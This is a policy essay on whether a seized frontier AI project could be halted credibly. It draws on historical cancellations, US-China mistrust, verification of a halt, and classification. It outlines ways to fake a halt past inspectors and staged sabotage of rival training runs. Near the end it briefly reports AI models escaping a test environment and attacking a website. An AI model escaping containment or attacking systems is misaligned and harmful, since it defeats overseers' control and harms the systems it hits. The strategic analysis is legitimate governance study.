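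Nixon gave up biological weapons, which American forces were not using, but kept the chemical stockpile and promised only not to use lethal chemical weapons first. The promise did not cover the tear gas and herbicides that American forces were using in Vietnam.

Nixon's reasoning for ending the US biological weapons programme resembled scientists' advice against the hydrogen bomb 20 years earlier. Both held that the United States could rely on weapons it already had. Nixon did not need to trust the Soviet Union, which later signed a treaty banning biological weapons but secretly expanded its own programme.

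### Carrying out the order

The announcement left open whether the ban covered toxins. These poisons come from living things but do not multiply in their victims, so officials could classify them as either biological or chemical weapons. Agencies disagreed about keeping them. In February 1970 Nixon renounced toxins too, including any that chemists might make without bacteria.

The army kept its main stock of germs at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas. Workers there began destroying it in May 1971, 18 months after the announcement, and took about a year to finish. The government handed part of Fort Detrick, the programme's research centre in Maryland, to cancer researchers. Army doctors stayed there to work on vaccines and treatments for many of the same diseases.

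Nixon's directive also allowed research into offensive uses where scientists needed it to develop a defence. The exception was reasonable, since it is hard to prepare for a weapon nobody understands, but somebody had to judge how much offensive research was enough. Officials who halted an AI project would have the same problem if safety researchers asked to train a dangerous model to learn how to control one.

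At least one agency did not fully comply with the president's order. In 1975 a Senate investigation revealed that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) still had about 11 grams of shellfish toxin and a little cobra venom, which a CIA scientist had kept. The poisons made no difference to the military balance, but someone could also defy an order to delete model weights, which are much easier to hide.

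### An aircraft that never flew on nuclear power

The US Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission spent 15 years trying to build a nuclear-powered military aircraft. It could in theory have flown for days without refuelling. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, put the total cost at about $1.04 billion. By the end, engineers had run jet engines on nuclear heat on the ground but had not built a prototype aircraft.

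President Kennedy ended the programme in March 1961, about two months after taking office. He told Congress that a militarily useful aircraft was still a "very remote" prospect and that even reaching the first experimental flight would cost at least another $1 billion. Time's *Grounded by the Budget* reported that several manufacturers complained loudly.

The programme had already survived other attempts to cut it. According to Edwards Air Force Base, Defence Secretary Charles Wilson abruptly cancelled its planned test flights in 1953. In 1956 the government dropped a plan for a nuclear-powered weapon system, and the engineers returned to experimental work. GAO criticised these repeated changes of direction, which had left the government with about $17 million of barely used facilities. Even Kennedy kept some of the research on reactors and high-temperature materials, though he moved it to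 the Atomic Energy Commission's budget.

The nuclear aircraft was easier to cancel because missiles could do its job. In the same message, Kennedy cut back the B-70, a bomber designed to fly at three times the speed of sound, because missiles would be cheaper and harder to destroy. But he kept a small number of prototypes in case the missiles fell short, at a total project cost of $1.3 billion. A president might treat a seized AI project the same way and call it a halt. The government would stop building models for general use, but a smaller team would continue the research to keep its options open.

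### Congress stops the supersonic airliner

Nixon decided to continue developing a supersonic airliner two months before he renounced biological weapons, although his own reviewers had advised against the airliner. Kennedy had launched the project in June 1963, days after the airline Pan American took options on the rival Anglo-French Concorde. He told Congress that the government might be justified in changing course or stopping if technical problems remained unsolved, the economics were poor, or the public would not tolerate the sonic booms.

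By 1969 all three had happened, according to *The Supersonic Transport* (2019). Boeing had abandoned its original design, and the aircraft had grown to more than twice the target weight. Its sonic boom during acceleration would be stronger than one that Kennedy's proposal had compared to a nearby explosion. *The U.S. Supersonic Transport Program 1961-1971* (Bugos, 1976) records that the expected price of each aircraft also rose, from $10-15 million in 1963 to $60-80 million by 1971.

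Nixon commissioned two reviews soon after he took office. For one, panels reporting to a committee of senior officials gave highly unfavourable assessments, and one panel found that the foreign competition was not materialising. For the other, outside experts led by the physicist Richard Garwin recommended that the government end the contracts. The administration tried to keep both reviews' findings confidential, and in September 1969 Nixon announced that he would continue the programme because he wanted the United States to lead the world in air transport.

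Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, privately recommended against the project. After Nixon decided to go ahead, DuBridge told a congressman, "I am a soldier", and supported it. Advisers to a seized AI project might likewise warn against building the next model, then defend the president's decision to build it.

Congress stopped the airliner after opponents took the argument to the public. William Shurcliff, a Boston scientist who had worked for Vannevar Bush during the war, founded a group against the sonic boom in 1967. He ran it from home in his spare time and built its membership to about 4,000. Representative Henry Reuss got the official committee's reports released. Garwin's report stayed secret until long after the dispute, but he testified publicly that one of these airliners would make as much airport noise as 50 jumbo jets taking off together.

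Political support for the airliner fell quickly. In 1967 Senator Warren Magnuson, whose state was home to Boeing, boasted that he could have taken half of the opponents' 19 votes if he had needed them. In December 1970 the Senate voted against the airliner by 52 to 41. Both houses voted to end the project in March 1971. NZPA-Reuter reported that the Senate's vote, by 51 to 46, denied it $134 million.

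In May 1971 the House tried to continue the supersonic transport project with money meant for closing it. The Senate rejected this by 58 votes to 37, according to The Press' *S.S.T. Vote* (1971). By then the government had spent about $1 billion without flying a prototype. Bugos reports that the House approved another $97.3 million to close the project, mostly to repay Boeing and General Electric for their share of the costs.

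Kennedy's list of reasons to stop did not bind Nixon. The annual budget was a more effective check, because the project needed new money from both houses of Congress and either could refuse it, so stopping the project did not require a presidential order. But members of Congress could judge the airliner because they knew about its noise, its cost and at least some of the experts' doubts. They would find a secret AI project far harder to judge.

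The United States started its supersonic airliner project to compete with foreign aircraft, and it lost little in that competition by cancelling. Concorde and its Soviet rival, the Tu-144, both needed large subsidies, and Invention & Technology's *The Other Ssts* counts only 20 Concordes and 17 Tu-144s. The officials who feared that a foreign aircraft would dominate the market were wrong in this case.

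### A tunnel in Texas

In October 1993, Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, which would have been the world's most powerful particle accelerator. The federal government and Texas had already spent more than $2 billion on it, and its tunnel was being dug in Texas. *It's Over* (American Institute of Physics, 1993) reports that a committee of both houses took two hours to make the final decision.

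Critics objected mainly to the collider's cost. AIP's *Looking Back* (1993) traces the estimate from a little over $4 billion to almost $11 billion, while Congress was under great pressure to cut the deficit. Many new members had promised to cut spending, and 81 of the 113 new members who voted in the key House vote opposed the collider. Even a leader of the campaign against it agreed that it was "good science".

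The collider also had too few supporters. The space station had many of the same problems but survived because it provided far more jobs across the country. Riordan, Hoddeson and Kolb, in their history of the collider, add that the Cold War had ended and the country was in a period of austerity. A poorly understood physics project without large foreign contributions was easy to cut.

A similar machine in Europe, the Large Hadron Collider, survived cost overruns of more than 40%. CERN, the laboratory that runs it, answers to a council of member states that usually works by consensus, so the project did not need a national legislature's approval every year. Riordan and colleagues count this among CERN's advantages. It might be a drawback for a dangerous AI project, since a joint project among allies could be harder for any one government to stop.

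### Sweden and South Africa give up the bomb

Sweden spent more than 20 years preparing to build nuclear weapons without ever formally deciding to build them. Jonter (2010), in *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968*, finds that by the end of this period Sweden could have produced them within a few years. It still lacked a plant to extract plutonium from reactor fuel, enough heavy water and a finished system for delivering the bombs. The cost of the weapons work is hard to separate from the cost of the civilian nuclear programme, because Sweden designed its reactors to serve both.

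In *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb*, Jonter (2019) gives Tage Erlander, prime minister from 1946 to 1969, much of the credit for ending Sweden's nuclear weapons programme. Erlander at first favoured a bomb, but his party was deeply divided and he came to doubt that nuclear weapons would make the country safer. He repeatedly persuaded both sides to put off the decision. Meanwhile, churches, unions and the women's wing of his party campaigned against the bomb, and public support for it fell from 40% in 1957 to 17% in 1965.

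Sweden's armed forces also lost interest in a bomb. The army and navy feared that it would shift money from them to the air force, while air force officers worried that it would threaten their new fighter programme. American officials opposed a Swedish bomb and lowered the cost of running civilian reactors that were less suited to making weapons. Swedish commanders also came to believe that American nuclear weapons protected their country, although there is no evidence that Washington ever told them so.

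Delaying the decision gave opponents of a Swedish bomb time to win, but scientists kept working in the meantime. From 1958, Swedish policy allowed only research into protection against nuclear attack. Jonter explains that the defence research agency used protection research as cover for studying weapon designs, so that Sweden could move quickly if the policy changed. Sweden renounced nuclear weapons in 1968, when it signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

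South Africa gave up nuclear bombs it had already built. By 1989 it had finished six and was working on a seventh. Its leaders saw them mainly as a diplomatic tool. If Soviet-backed forces threatened the country, the government could reveal them and press Western powers to intervene.

F. W. de Klerk became president of South Africa in September 1989 and ordered an end to its nuclear weapons programme within months. The threat to the country had faded, since Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was ending. He also wanted to end South Africa's isolation, and nuclear weapons stood in the way. Some critics suspect that he wanted to keep the bombs from the Black majority government likely to follow his own. The programme cost less than a billion rand, according to official estimates.

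Engineers took South Africa's nuclear bombs apart in secret, and the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. President de Klerk told parliament about the bombs only in March 1993. His government had destroyed the design documents, but international inspectors could check the production records against the remaining uranium. Inspectors could not confirm the deletion of an AI model this way, because model weights leave no such material to measure.

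### How often do governments cancel programmes?

These six cases cannot show how likely a cancellation is, because people remember the cancellations that wasted a fortune or caused a political fight. The Manhattan Project is unrepresentative too, since it is famous for succeeding.

Defence departments often cancel programmes with less publicity. In his 1961 message, Kennedy also dropped two planned squadrons of Titan missiles, retired the unreliable Snark missile and cancelled a plan to put Polaris missiles on a cruiser. The US Navy had spent just over $3 billion on the A-12 aircraft when it ended the contract in January 1991 because the contractors had defaulted, according to GAO's *Naval Aviation*.

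An overall cancellation rate could still mislead. Suppose a country has 100 large programmes, 40 of them in serious trouble and 60 going well, and it cancels half of the troubled programmes and one in 20 of the others. The overall rate is 23%, but a programme that is going well has only a 5% chance of being cancelled.

A seized AI project would probably be going well technically, because the government would have taken it over for being too capable. The trouble would be that officials feared its success would kill their own citizens, and the record contains hardly any cases of that kind. The troubled programmes above were mostly late, expensive or useless, and that fear was not why officials stopped them.

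### Would a seized AI project be easy to cancel?

The table compares the programmes on the conditions that seem to matter most.

| Programme | Did it work? | Did the armed forces want it? | What made it easier to give up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US biological weapons | Yes | The Joint Chiefs did, but not strongly | Nuclear weapons |
| Nuclear aircraft | No | The air force funded about half of it | Missiles |
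| Supersonic airliner | Not economically | It was a civilian project | Ordinary jets |
| Super Collider | Unfinished | It was a civilian project | Few jobs at stake |
| Swedish bomb | Nearly ready | Divided by the 1960s | Supposed American protection |
| South African bomb | Yes | It was mainly a political tool | The threat had faded |

A state would probably not cancel a frontier AI project for having low military value. The National Security Agency used Mythos during the Pentagon's ban, which suggests that such projects have considerable military value.

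The government might have a substitute, though, since agencies could keep using the seized project's finished models or buy newer ones from another company. Buying from another company would make it politically easy to close the project, because officials would lose little, but development would continue at that company.

An AI project is less likely than the collider was to be cancelled over cost. The collider had produced only a partly dug tunnel, while a leading AI company has paying customers, and officials could expect its next model to earn money too. But if revenue collapsed after a takeover, the project would need public money, which Congress could refuse to provide.

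A seizure might weaken the project's political support by removing the investors and executives who would otherwise lobby to keep it open, and rival companies would gain from its closure. But its data centres and suppliers might be spread across many states, which would give it supporters in Congress like those who saved the space station.

A change in the threat would favour a halt most if the government believed that China had stopped too, or could no longer catch up. De Klerk could dismantle South Africa's nuclear weapons because he no longer expected the war they were meant to prevent. But an American president who seized an AI project during an intelligence explosion would probably be more afraid of foreign rivals than before.

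A leader's willingness to cancel matters, but Nixon's decisions in autumn 1969 suggest that it depends on the programme. He gave up biological weapons even though they worked, and continued with an airliner that did not work. He had little to lose by giving up the weapons, but he believed that the airliner carried American prestige, and he faced a foreign competitor in public.

A programme would be hardest to stop if it were succeeding, the military valued it and a rival were matching it. None of the six fully meets all three conditions. Biological weapons come closest, because they worked and the Soviet Union had them too, but American commanders could manage without them. The hydrogen bomb came closer still in 1950, despite doubts about whether it would work, and Truman went ahead with it. None of these leaders halted a programme under all three conditions, and a president who did so with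 a leading AI project would need to believe that it endangered the United States more than a rival's would.

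## How would rival governments read a seizure?

A president who seized an AI project would have to explain the seizure to Beijing as well as to Americans, and Chinese officials would have little reason to trust the explanation. If they decided the United States was racing, they might speed up their own work or try to sabotage the American project. Either response would make a real halt harder to sustain.

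Political scientists call this problem a security dilemma. A state takes a step to protect itself, another state feels threatened and responds, and the response seems to confirm the first state's fears. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attackers have the advantage and nobody can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. A seizure during an intelligence explosion might meet both conditions.

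### What outsiders could see

In the first few days, a seizure meant to halt a project would look much like one meant to speed it up. In either case, officials would need to prevent theft, so they would take over the buildings, guard the model weights, restrict travel by the staff and stop them talking to outsiders. Even a government that wanted to speed up the project might pause training and leave the chips idle while new managers checked the systems or moved equipment to a secure site.

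The differences would appear over the following weeks and months.

| Sign | After a halt | In a race | How a government might fake a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Training clusters stand idle | They run at full load | Train somewhere else |
| Researchers | They can leave, travel and take other jobs | They stay at secure sites, and recruits join them | Release most and keep the best |
| Chip orders | The project cancels them | The project enlarges them | Buy through another agency |
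| Inspections | Outsiders visit and can return | Officials refuse | Show only some of the sites |
| Legal orders | A published order bans training | Orders are secret or do not mention training | Publish one order and sign another |
| Other American companies | They face the same ban | They join the project or carry on | Ban training but grant secret exemptions |

Chinese analysts should give most weight to signs of a halt that would set back a government that was still racing. Such a government could easily publish an order to halt, but it would lose time every day it left its chips idle.

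Suppose the analysts are initially 20% confident that the United States is halting. They think a halting government would publish an order 90% of the time, and a racing government would publish one 60% of the time as a cover story. When the order appears, their confidence rises to just 27%. If they expect to see idle data centres 80% of the time after a halt and 10% of the time in a race, seeing them would raise their confidence to 75%. If they expect inspections to succeed 90% of the time after a halt and 20% of the time in a race, successful inspections would raise it to 93%. These figures are invented, and treating the signs as independent may overstate the analysts' confidence, since a government that was good at faking one sign might be good at faking the rest.

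Rival governments would also find it harder to detect a halt in training if the government that seized the project let customers keep using finished models. The data centres would still draw a lot of power, and analysts would have to work out whether the chips were running existing models for customers or training new ones.

### Silence in the physics journals

The Soviet Union first suspected the American atomic bomb project partly because American physicists had stopped publishing nuclear research. The New York Review of Books recounts this in a review of the historian David Holloway's work. Soviet nuclear research had halted in 1941, when most physicists moved to war work. Georgy Flyorov, a young physicist, wanted to restart it but could not persuade his colleagues or the government. Then he noticed that American journals were no longer printing new papers on nuclear physics. He concluded,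 correctly, that the Americans had a secret project, and wrote to Stalin in April 1942.

It is unclear whether the letter would have changed much by itself. Spies supplied better evidence, and Holloway writes in *Stalin and the Bomb* that by early 1945 they had given Moscow a good overall idea of what the Americans were doing. But Stalin made the bomb a high-priority industrial effort only after Hiroshima. Two weeks after the bombing, on August 20, 1945, he set up a special committee under Lavrenty Beria. According to Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, hundreds of thousands of people, including construction workers, worked at the programme's sites in the late 1940s.

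Stalin knew about the American bomb project for months before he tried to match it at full speed. Seeing the bomb work seems to have mattered more than knowing it was coming, although the end of the war also freed people and money. Chinese leaders have already seen what frontier models can do, so they might not wait as long.

If a seized AI project stopped publishing, rival governments would have trouble telling whether it had been halted or was accelerating in secret. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and correctly inferred that they were secretly working on a bomb. But a halted AI project would also publish no new research, so an analyst who reasoned as Flyorov did might mistake the halt for a secret race.

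### Did Moscow believe Nixon?

The United States ended its offensive biological weapons programme after Nixon renounced it in 1969, and did much of the dismantling in public view. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972, but soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian network of laboratories and factories that secretly developed them. The whole Soviet programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

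Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who defected in 1992, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and had assumed the Americans were hiding their programme more carefully. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, argued that American intelligence had encouraged this belief by using double agents to pass Moscow false reports of a secret programme.

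Alibek's testimony is good evidence of what the staff thought, but weaker evidence of why the leadership expanded the programme, because he joined Biopreparat in 1975, after the expansion had begun. Soviet leaders also had motives that did not depend on American cheating. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov had told them that genetic engineering could produce better weapons, and military funding would help a field of science that Stalin's government had badly damaged. The treaty provided for no routine inspections, so Soviet leaders could expect to violate it without being caught.

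Many Soviet officials probably did disbelieve the Americans, and their disbelief was convenient for them. In December 1991 Alibek toured former American weapons sites with a Soviet inspection team, and the disused buildings convinced him that the programme was over. By his account, his superiors still wanted a report to the contrary.

This history gives little reason to expect a rival to copy an American halt. Inspections in the early 1970s might have changed some minds in Moscow, but Soviet leaders who believed the Americans had stopped might also have seen a chance to get ahead. The Soviet programme continued even after anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people.

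### Is the race a trust dilemma?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that two well-informed governments would both prefer not to build superintelligence, and would race only if each expected the other to.

They start from the assumptions behind the case for racing. One is that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, large enough to defeat even a nuclear power. The other is that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman do not defend these assumptions. They argue that anyone who accepts them should be afraid to race, for three reasons:

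- A rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack before it was finished.
- A system that could overwhelm every army would be fatal to its makers too if they lost control of it. It would also have to improve very suddenly, since otherwise rivals would keep up, and a sudden leap leaves the least time to work out how to control it.
- The few people in charge of such a system could dominate their own country, so an American victory might end the democracy it was supposed to protect.

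The table gives the values that Katzke and Futerman assign to each outcome, with higher numbers being better. (Their own table seems to list the two unequal results in reverse order, but their explanation makes the meaning clear.)

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | US 10, China 10 | US 0, China 2 |
| **US races** | US 2, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 10 by also holding back and 2 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. It therefore does better by matching China's choice, and the same is true for China. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so neither has much reason to trust a promise of restraint.

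Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspectors would not have to be perfect. On their numbers, a government should hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that its rival will too. But this figure depends heavily on the values assigned to winning alone and to falling behind. The next table varies those two values and keeps theirs for the other two outcomes.

| Value of racing alone | Confidence needed if falling behind is worth 0 | Confidence needed if falling behind is worth −10 |
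|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 58% |
| 8 | 33% | 85% |
| 12 | No confidence is enough | No confidence is enough |

The bottom row is a prisoner's dilemma. A government would be in that position if it thought it could control superintelligence and preferred winning to having both sides stop. It might be badly wrong about the danger, but it would still race because of that mistake. The Soviet biological programme may have been an example.

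The right-hand column is also a problem for Katzke and Futerman. They describe being at an adversary's mercy as the worst outcome a state can imagine, yet their table rates it only slightly worse than a race. The small gap makes sense if a race would probably end in war or loss of control. Someone who thinks a race is survivable would make the gap much larger and would want far better proof that the other side had stopped.

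Katzke and Futerman give an example in which fear of a rival outweighs caution. The United States estimates a 10% chance that its own superintelligence would escape control, and a 20% chance that China would build one if the United States did not. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. A credible halt on both sides could reverse this choice by lowering the second estimate below 10%.

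Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verifying a halt to superintelligence development. Arms control often fails because inspectors who can see enough to catch cheating can also see military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think this problem would be milder for superintelligence, because building it would require huge data centres that satellites can see, and because states would not yet depend on it. They suggest keeping the chips used for training away from those that run military AI, so that inspectors could visit the training sites without learning about the military systems.

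At first, a seized company's chips would serve customers, government agencies and researchers at once, so officials would have to separate these uses before they could let inspectors in. Katzke and Futerman also admit that checking would get harder if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to train with far fewer chips.

### Sabotage

A rival that did not believe the project had halted might try to halt it by sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states would sabotage any rival that made a bid for dominance through AI, and that the prospect of sabotage should deter such bids. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. A state could begin by spying on a rival's project, then secretly corrupt its training runs, then openly attack its power supply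 or cooling, and finally bomb the data centres. They think the leading powers are already vulnerable to each other's sabotage, and want governments to spell out what would provoke an attack and to build data centres far from cities.

The threat could give a government that had seized a project a reason to stop, because officials who expected China to ruin the next training run would gain less from starting it. But a government that was halting in good faith would also face the threat, because Chinese planners might attack before they understood what it was doing. Katzke and Futerman point out that moving the work to one secure place makes it easier to destroy in a single strike. They also describe a war game about an AI race in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

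The main objection to relying on sabotage is that a government has to know when to attack. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that spies might miss a breakthrough or take harmless work for a dangerous project. Satellites cannot photograph a new method, which can matter more than a new building. In an intelligence explosion, leaders might have only weeks to notice the danger, agree on what it was and order an attack.

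Sabotage is also a less dependable deterrent than nuclear retaliation. A nuclear power deters its enemy by threatening to strike back after an attack, so it can wait, whereas a saboteur has to strike before the project succeeds and so has a reason to hurry. Destroying a data centre might not stop the work, because a copy of the model weights could survive.

An uncertain threat can still deter, because a president might hesitate over a training run that had even a modest chance of starting a war. But good security could raise the risk of war. Katzke and Futerman argue that China can keep up if it can steal an American project's results, but may otherwise have to choose between attacking and losing. A government that locked down a seized project against spies would therefore need to give Beijing another way to find out that the work had stopped.

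### How Chinese analysts read 2026

Chinese commentators have already read sinister motives into American actions milder than a seizure. The Cairo Review reports that Chinese analysts took the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and the presence of Anthropic engineers at the NSA, as proof that Washington would not let a company's safety commitments get in the way of national security. In June 2026, the NSA was also reported to be using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) describes Chinese officials as privately afraid that the model could become an offensive cyber weapon.

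The Cairo Review predicted that Beijing would see the June order against Fable 5 more as further evidence that American laboratories belong to a national security system than as a dispute about safety. That forecast is plausible, and worrying for anyone planning a halt, because the order restricted an American model and officials justified it on security grounds.

Some Chinese readings are more mixed. In *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, a Chinese-language essay from September, Zhou Li (2026) described Washington as tightening state control over AI. He cited talks about moving roughly 5% of the leading companies' shares into a vehicle chosen by the government. But he also noted that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk while the American military was reportedly using generative AI to select targets in Iran. He took this as a sign of deep disagreement inside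 the American government about who should control AI. A reader of his essay might consider that a seizure could have more than one purpose.

American calls for caution meet similar suspicion. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) attacked a policy paper in which Anthropic urged Washington to take tougher measures against Chinese AI. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Beijing dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and saw the calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. The suspicion has some basis, since Anthropic warned about the dangers of AI in the same year that it lobbied to keep China behind.

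*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Liu expected AI to overtake his own speciality within a year, but thought that if he slacked off, other companies would still develop their models. He especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. An American government takeover of Anthropic would probably not reassure him.

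### The *Qiushi* essay

Chinese officials take the loss of control over AI seriously. In September, the minister of state security published an essay on six main risks from AI, including a threat to the political regime (Rao 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*).

A stronger warning appeared on November 16 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. During an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that people did not expect and could even threaten human survival, Qing wrote. The China specialist Matt Sheehan, cited in *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

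The essay does not call for slower development, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. It blames unnamed countries for repeated rounds of export controls, which it says have damaged trust and made it harder to cooperate on military AI and joint risk assessment. It also objects to countries that stretch the idea of national security or put their own security above others'. An American president who seized a project in the name of national security while keeping the chip controls would closely fit this complaint.

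Its advice is to begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build trust from there. That is sensible for a slow-moving problem, but it would be little help to two governments with only a few weeks to decide whether a seizure in California had halted the project.

### The talks between Trump and Xi

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI but have not agreed on anything that would help Beijing interpret a seizure. At a White House summit on September 24, 2026, Xi called for AI to remain under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Two days later the governments agreed to set up a formal dialogue on AI, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

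That same day, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He also ruled out joining forces with Beijing on AI because "we're leading by a lot" (ChinaTechNews, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). His remarks suggest that he valued winning more than mutual restraint, which would make the race look to him like a prisoner's dilemma.

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions AI in one sentence, which says that Xi asked for more coordination on safety risks and said that AI must always stay under human control. Trump said the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, added that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed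 that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the dispute over AI chips and export controls remained unsettled.

Human involvement in military decisions is worth having, but either country could honour that agreement while training the most dangerous model ever made. The Cairo Review had predicted little more, and said the dialogue would be most useful for managing crises, for instance if the two countries agreed on how to report incidents and which kinds of AI-assisted cyberattack were out of bounds. Officials would want such a channel in the event of a seizure, provided they had already used it for something smaller.

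### Making a halt believable

An American government that meant to halt the project would be more likely to be believed if it warned Beijing before the seizure, or within hours of it. The message would need to name the data centres involved and say when their power use should fall. Chinese analysts could check that prediction with their own satellites, so it would be more convincing than an assurance.

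The halt would also have to cover the other leading American companies. If the government closed one and let two continue, China would have no reason to believe the United States had stopped. Military access would matter just as much, because if the Pentagon kept testing and improving the seized model, Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that the American military had acquired a weapon.

Inspections would provide the strongest evidence but would be the hardest to arrange. Katzke and Futerman suggest combining satellites with outside auditors, whistleblowers and devices built into the chips, so that anyone cheating would have to fool all of them. The government could start by opening the seized project's own training clusters to inspectors. Inspectors still could not prove that no copy of the weights existed elsewhere, a problem Barnett warns about when weights are deleted. But they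 could show that the known clusters were idle, which would make a large secret training run less likely.

The United States could also make its halt conditional, stopping for 90 days and promising to extend the halt for as long as China's largest clusters stayed idle too. This would limit what the United States lost if China cheated, and give Beijing a reason to join. But a government that intended to race might also announce a short halt while it reorganised, so the first 90 days would have to include inspections.

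### How China might control its own companies

The Chinese government could respond without seizing anything. The Cairo Review explains that it already steers its AI companies through model registration, data rules, purchasing, computing power and the Party's presence inside firms. The magazine lists the conditions that might lead Beijing to go further:

- An indispensable company resists state guidance.
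- An AI model causes a major safety or political incident.
- War or a crisis over Taiwan threatens the supply of computing power or models.
- American laboratories cross a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private firms whose interests differ from the state's.
- Chinese companies rely too heavily on foreign computing or capital.

An American seizure would look like evidence that the fourth condition had been met. The Cairo Review expects Beijing to start with tighter licences, guaranteed government access to models, control over who gets chips, and partnerships with state companies or national laboratories. Each of these measures could support either a race or a halt. For example, a ministry that allocates chips can give them to the most promising company or withhold them from everyone.

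Stronger state control might slow Chinese development even if Beijing wanted to speed it up. The leading companies depend on young engineers, outside customers and freedom to experiment, and some of the best researchers might leave if officials took charge. According to the Cairo Review, Chinese leaders understand this, which is one reason they have preferred to steer companies rather than own them. They might take control anyway if they thought the United States was about to win.

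The Cairo Review finds no evidence that China's AI companies have been deeply involved in its military industry, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI in the United States. If an American seizure frightened Beijing into turning these companies to military work, American officials would have a new reason to restart the project they had closed. Washington could reduce this risk by telling Beijing in advance which controls on Chinese companies it would accept as matching its own halt.

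## What would classification do to outside scrutiny?

Classification, which legally limits information to people the government has cleared, would help protect a seized AI project's model weights, but it would also silence most of the people who can now warn the public that a project is dangerous. Americans outside the government would depend mostly on what officials chose to tell them, and classification could reduce that to almost nothing. Foreign governments could still use satellites and spies to judge what the project was doing.

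### How classification works

The United States classifies most national security information under an executive order that President Obama signed in 2009. The order sets three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Officials choose the level according to how much harm a leak would do, and Top Secret is for information whose leak would do "exceptionally grave damage" to national security.

To read a secret document, a person must have a clearance, which is granted after a background investigation, and sign a promise not to disclose what the document says. They must also need the information for their job. Because of this last condition, called "need to know", even a general with the highest clearance cannot browse secrets at will.

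The most sensitive programmes add compartments, each with its own list of approved people. Someone on one list may not know that another exists. Groves ran the Manhattan Project much this way, and most workers at the uranium plants did not know what they were making. Compartments limit what any one spy can steal, but they leave very few people who know enough to see that a whole programme has gone wrong.

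The 2009 order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so officials cannot use it to classify a private company's research. A takeover would remove that obstacle.

The rule for nuclear information is stricter. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the category Restricted Data, which covers the design and manufacture of atomic weapons, the production of the nuclear material in them, and the use of that material to generate power. This information is secret from the moment it exists, even if no official has classified it, and stays secret until the government releases it.

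As written, the rule applies even to a private citizen who works out a bomb design at home. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The writer, Howard Morland, had pieced it together from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the rule can bind people who never had access to secrets.

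No law automatically classifies AI ideas developed outside the government. If Congress passed one, a university researcher who thought of a cheaper way to train models might commit a crime by emailing it to a colleague. The law could help a halt by slowing the spread of dangerous methods. But it would also make it risky for independent scientists to check the government's claims about what the seized project had built.

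### Who can warn the public now?

At least six groups can expose a danger at an AI company. Full classification would weaken all of them.

| Group | What they can do now | After classification |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Test models and publish the results | Officials choose the testers and decide what they may publish |
| Authors of company safety reports | Describe tests and failures when a model comes out | They write for cleared readers only |
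| Employees | Complain, resign or talk to the press | They risk prison if they disclose secrets |
| Journalists | Interview staff and publish leaks | Their sources risk prison |
| Courts | Order a company to hand over documents | The government can refuse to produce secrets |
| Competitors | Test a rival's model and report its flaws | They have no access to the model |

Several of these channels worked in 2026. Amazon's researchers found the flaw in Fable's safeguards that led to the June order. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, told the Commerce Department that an independent researcher had reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment onto the open internet. After an OpenAI system attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, Anthropic confirmed that its own models had done something similar three times, according to Fortune (2026).

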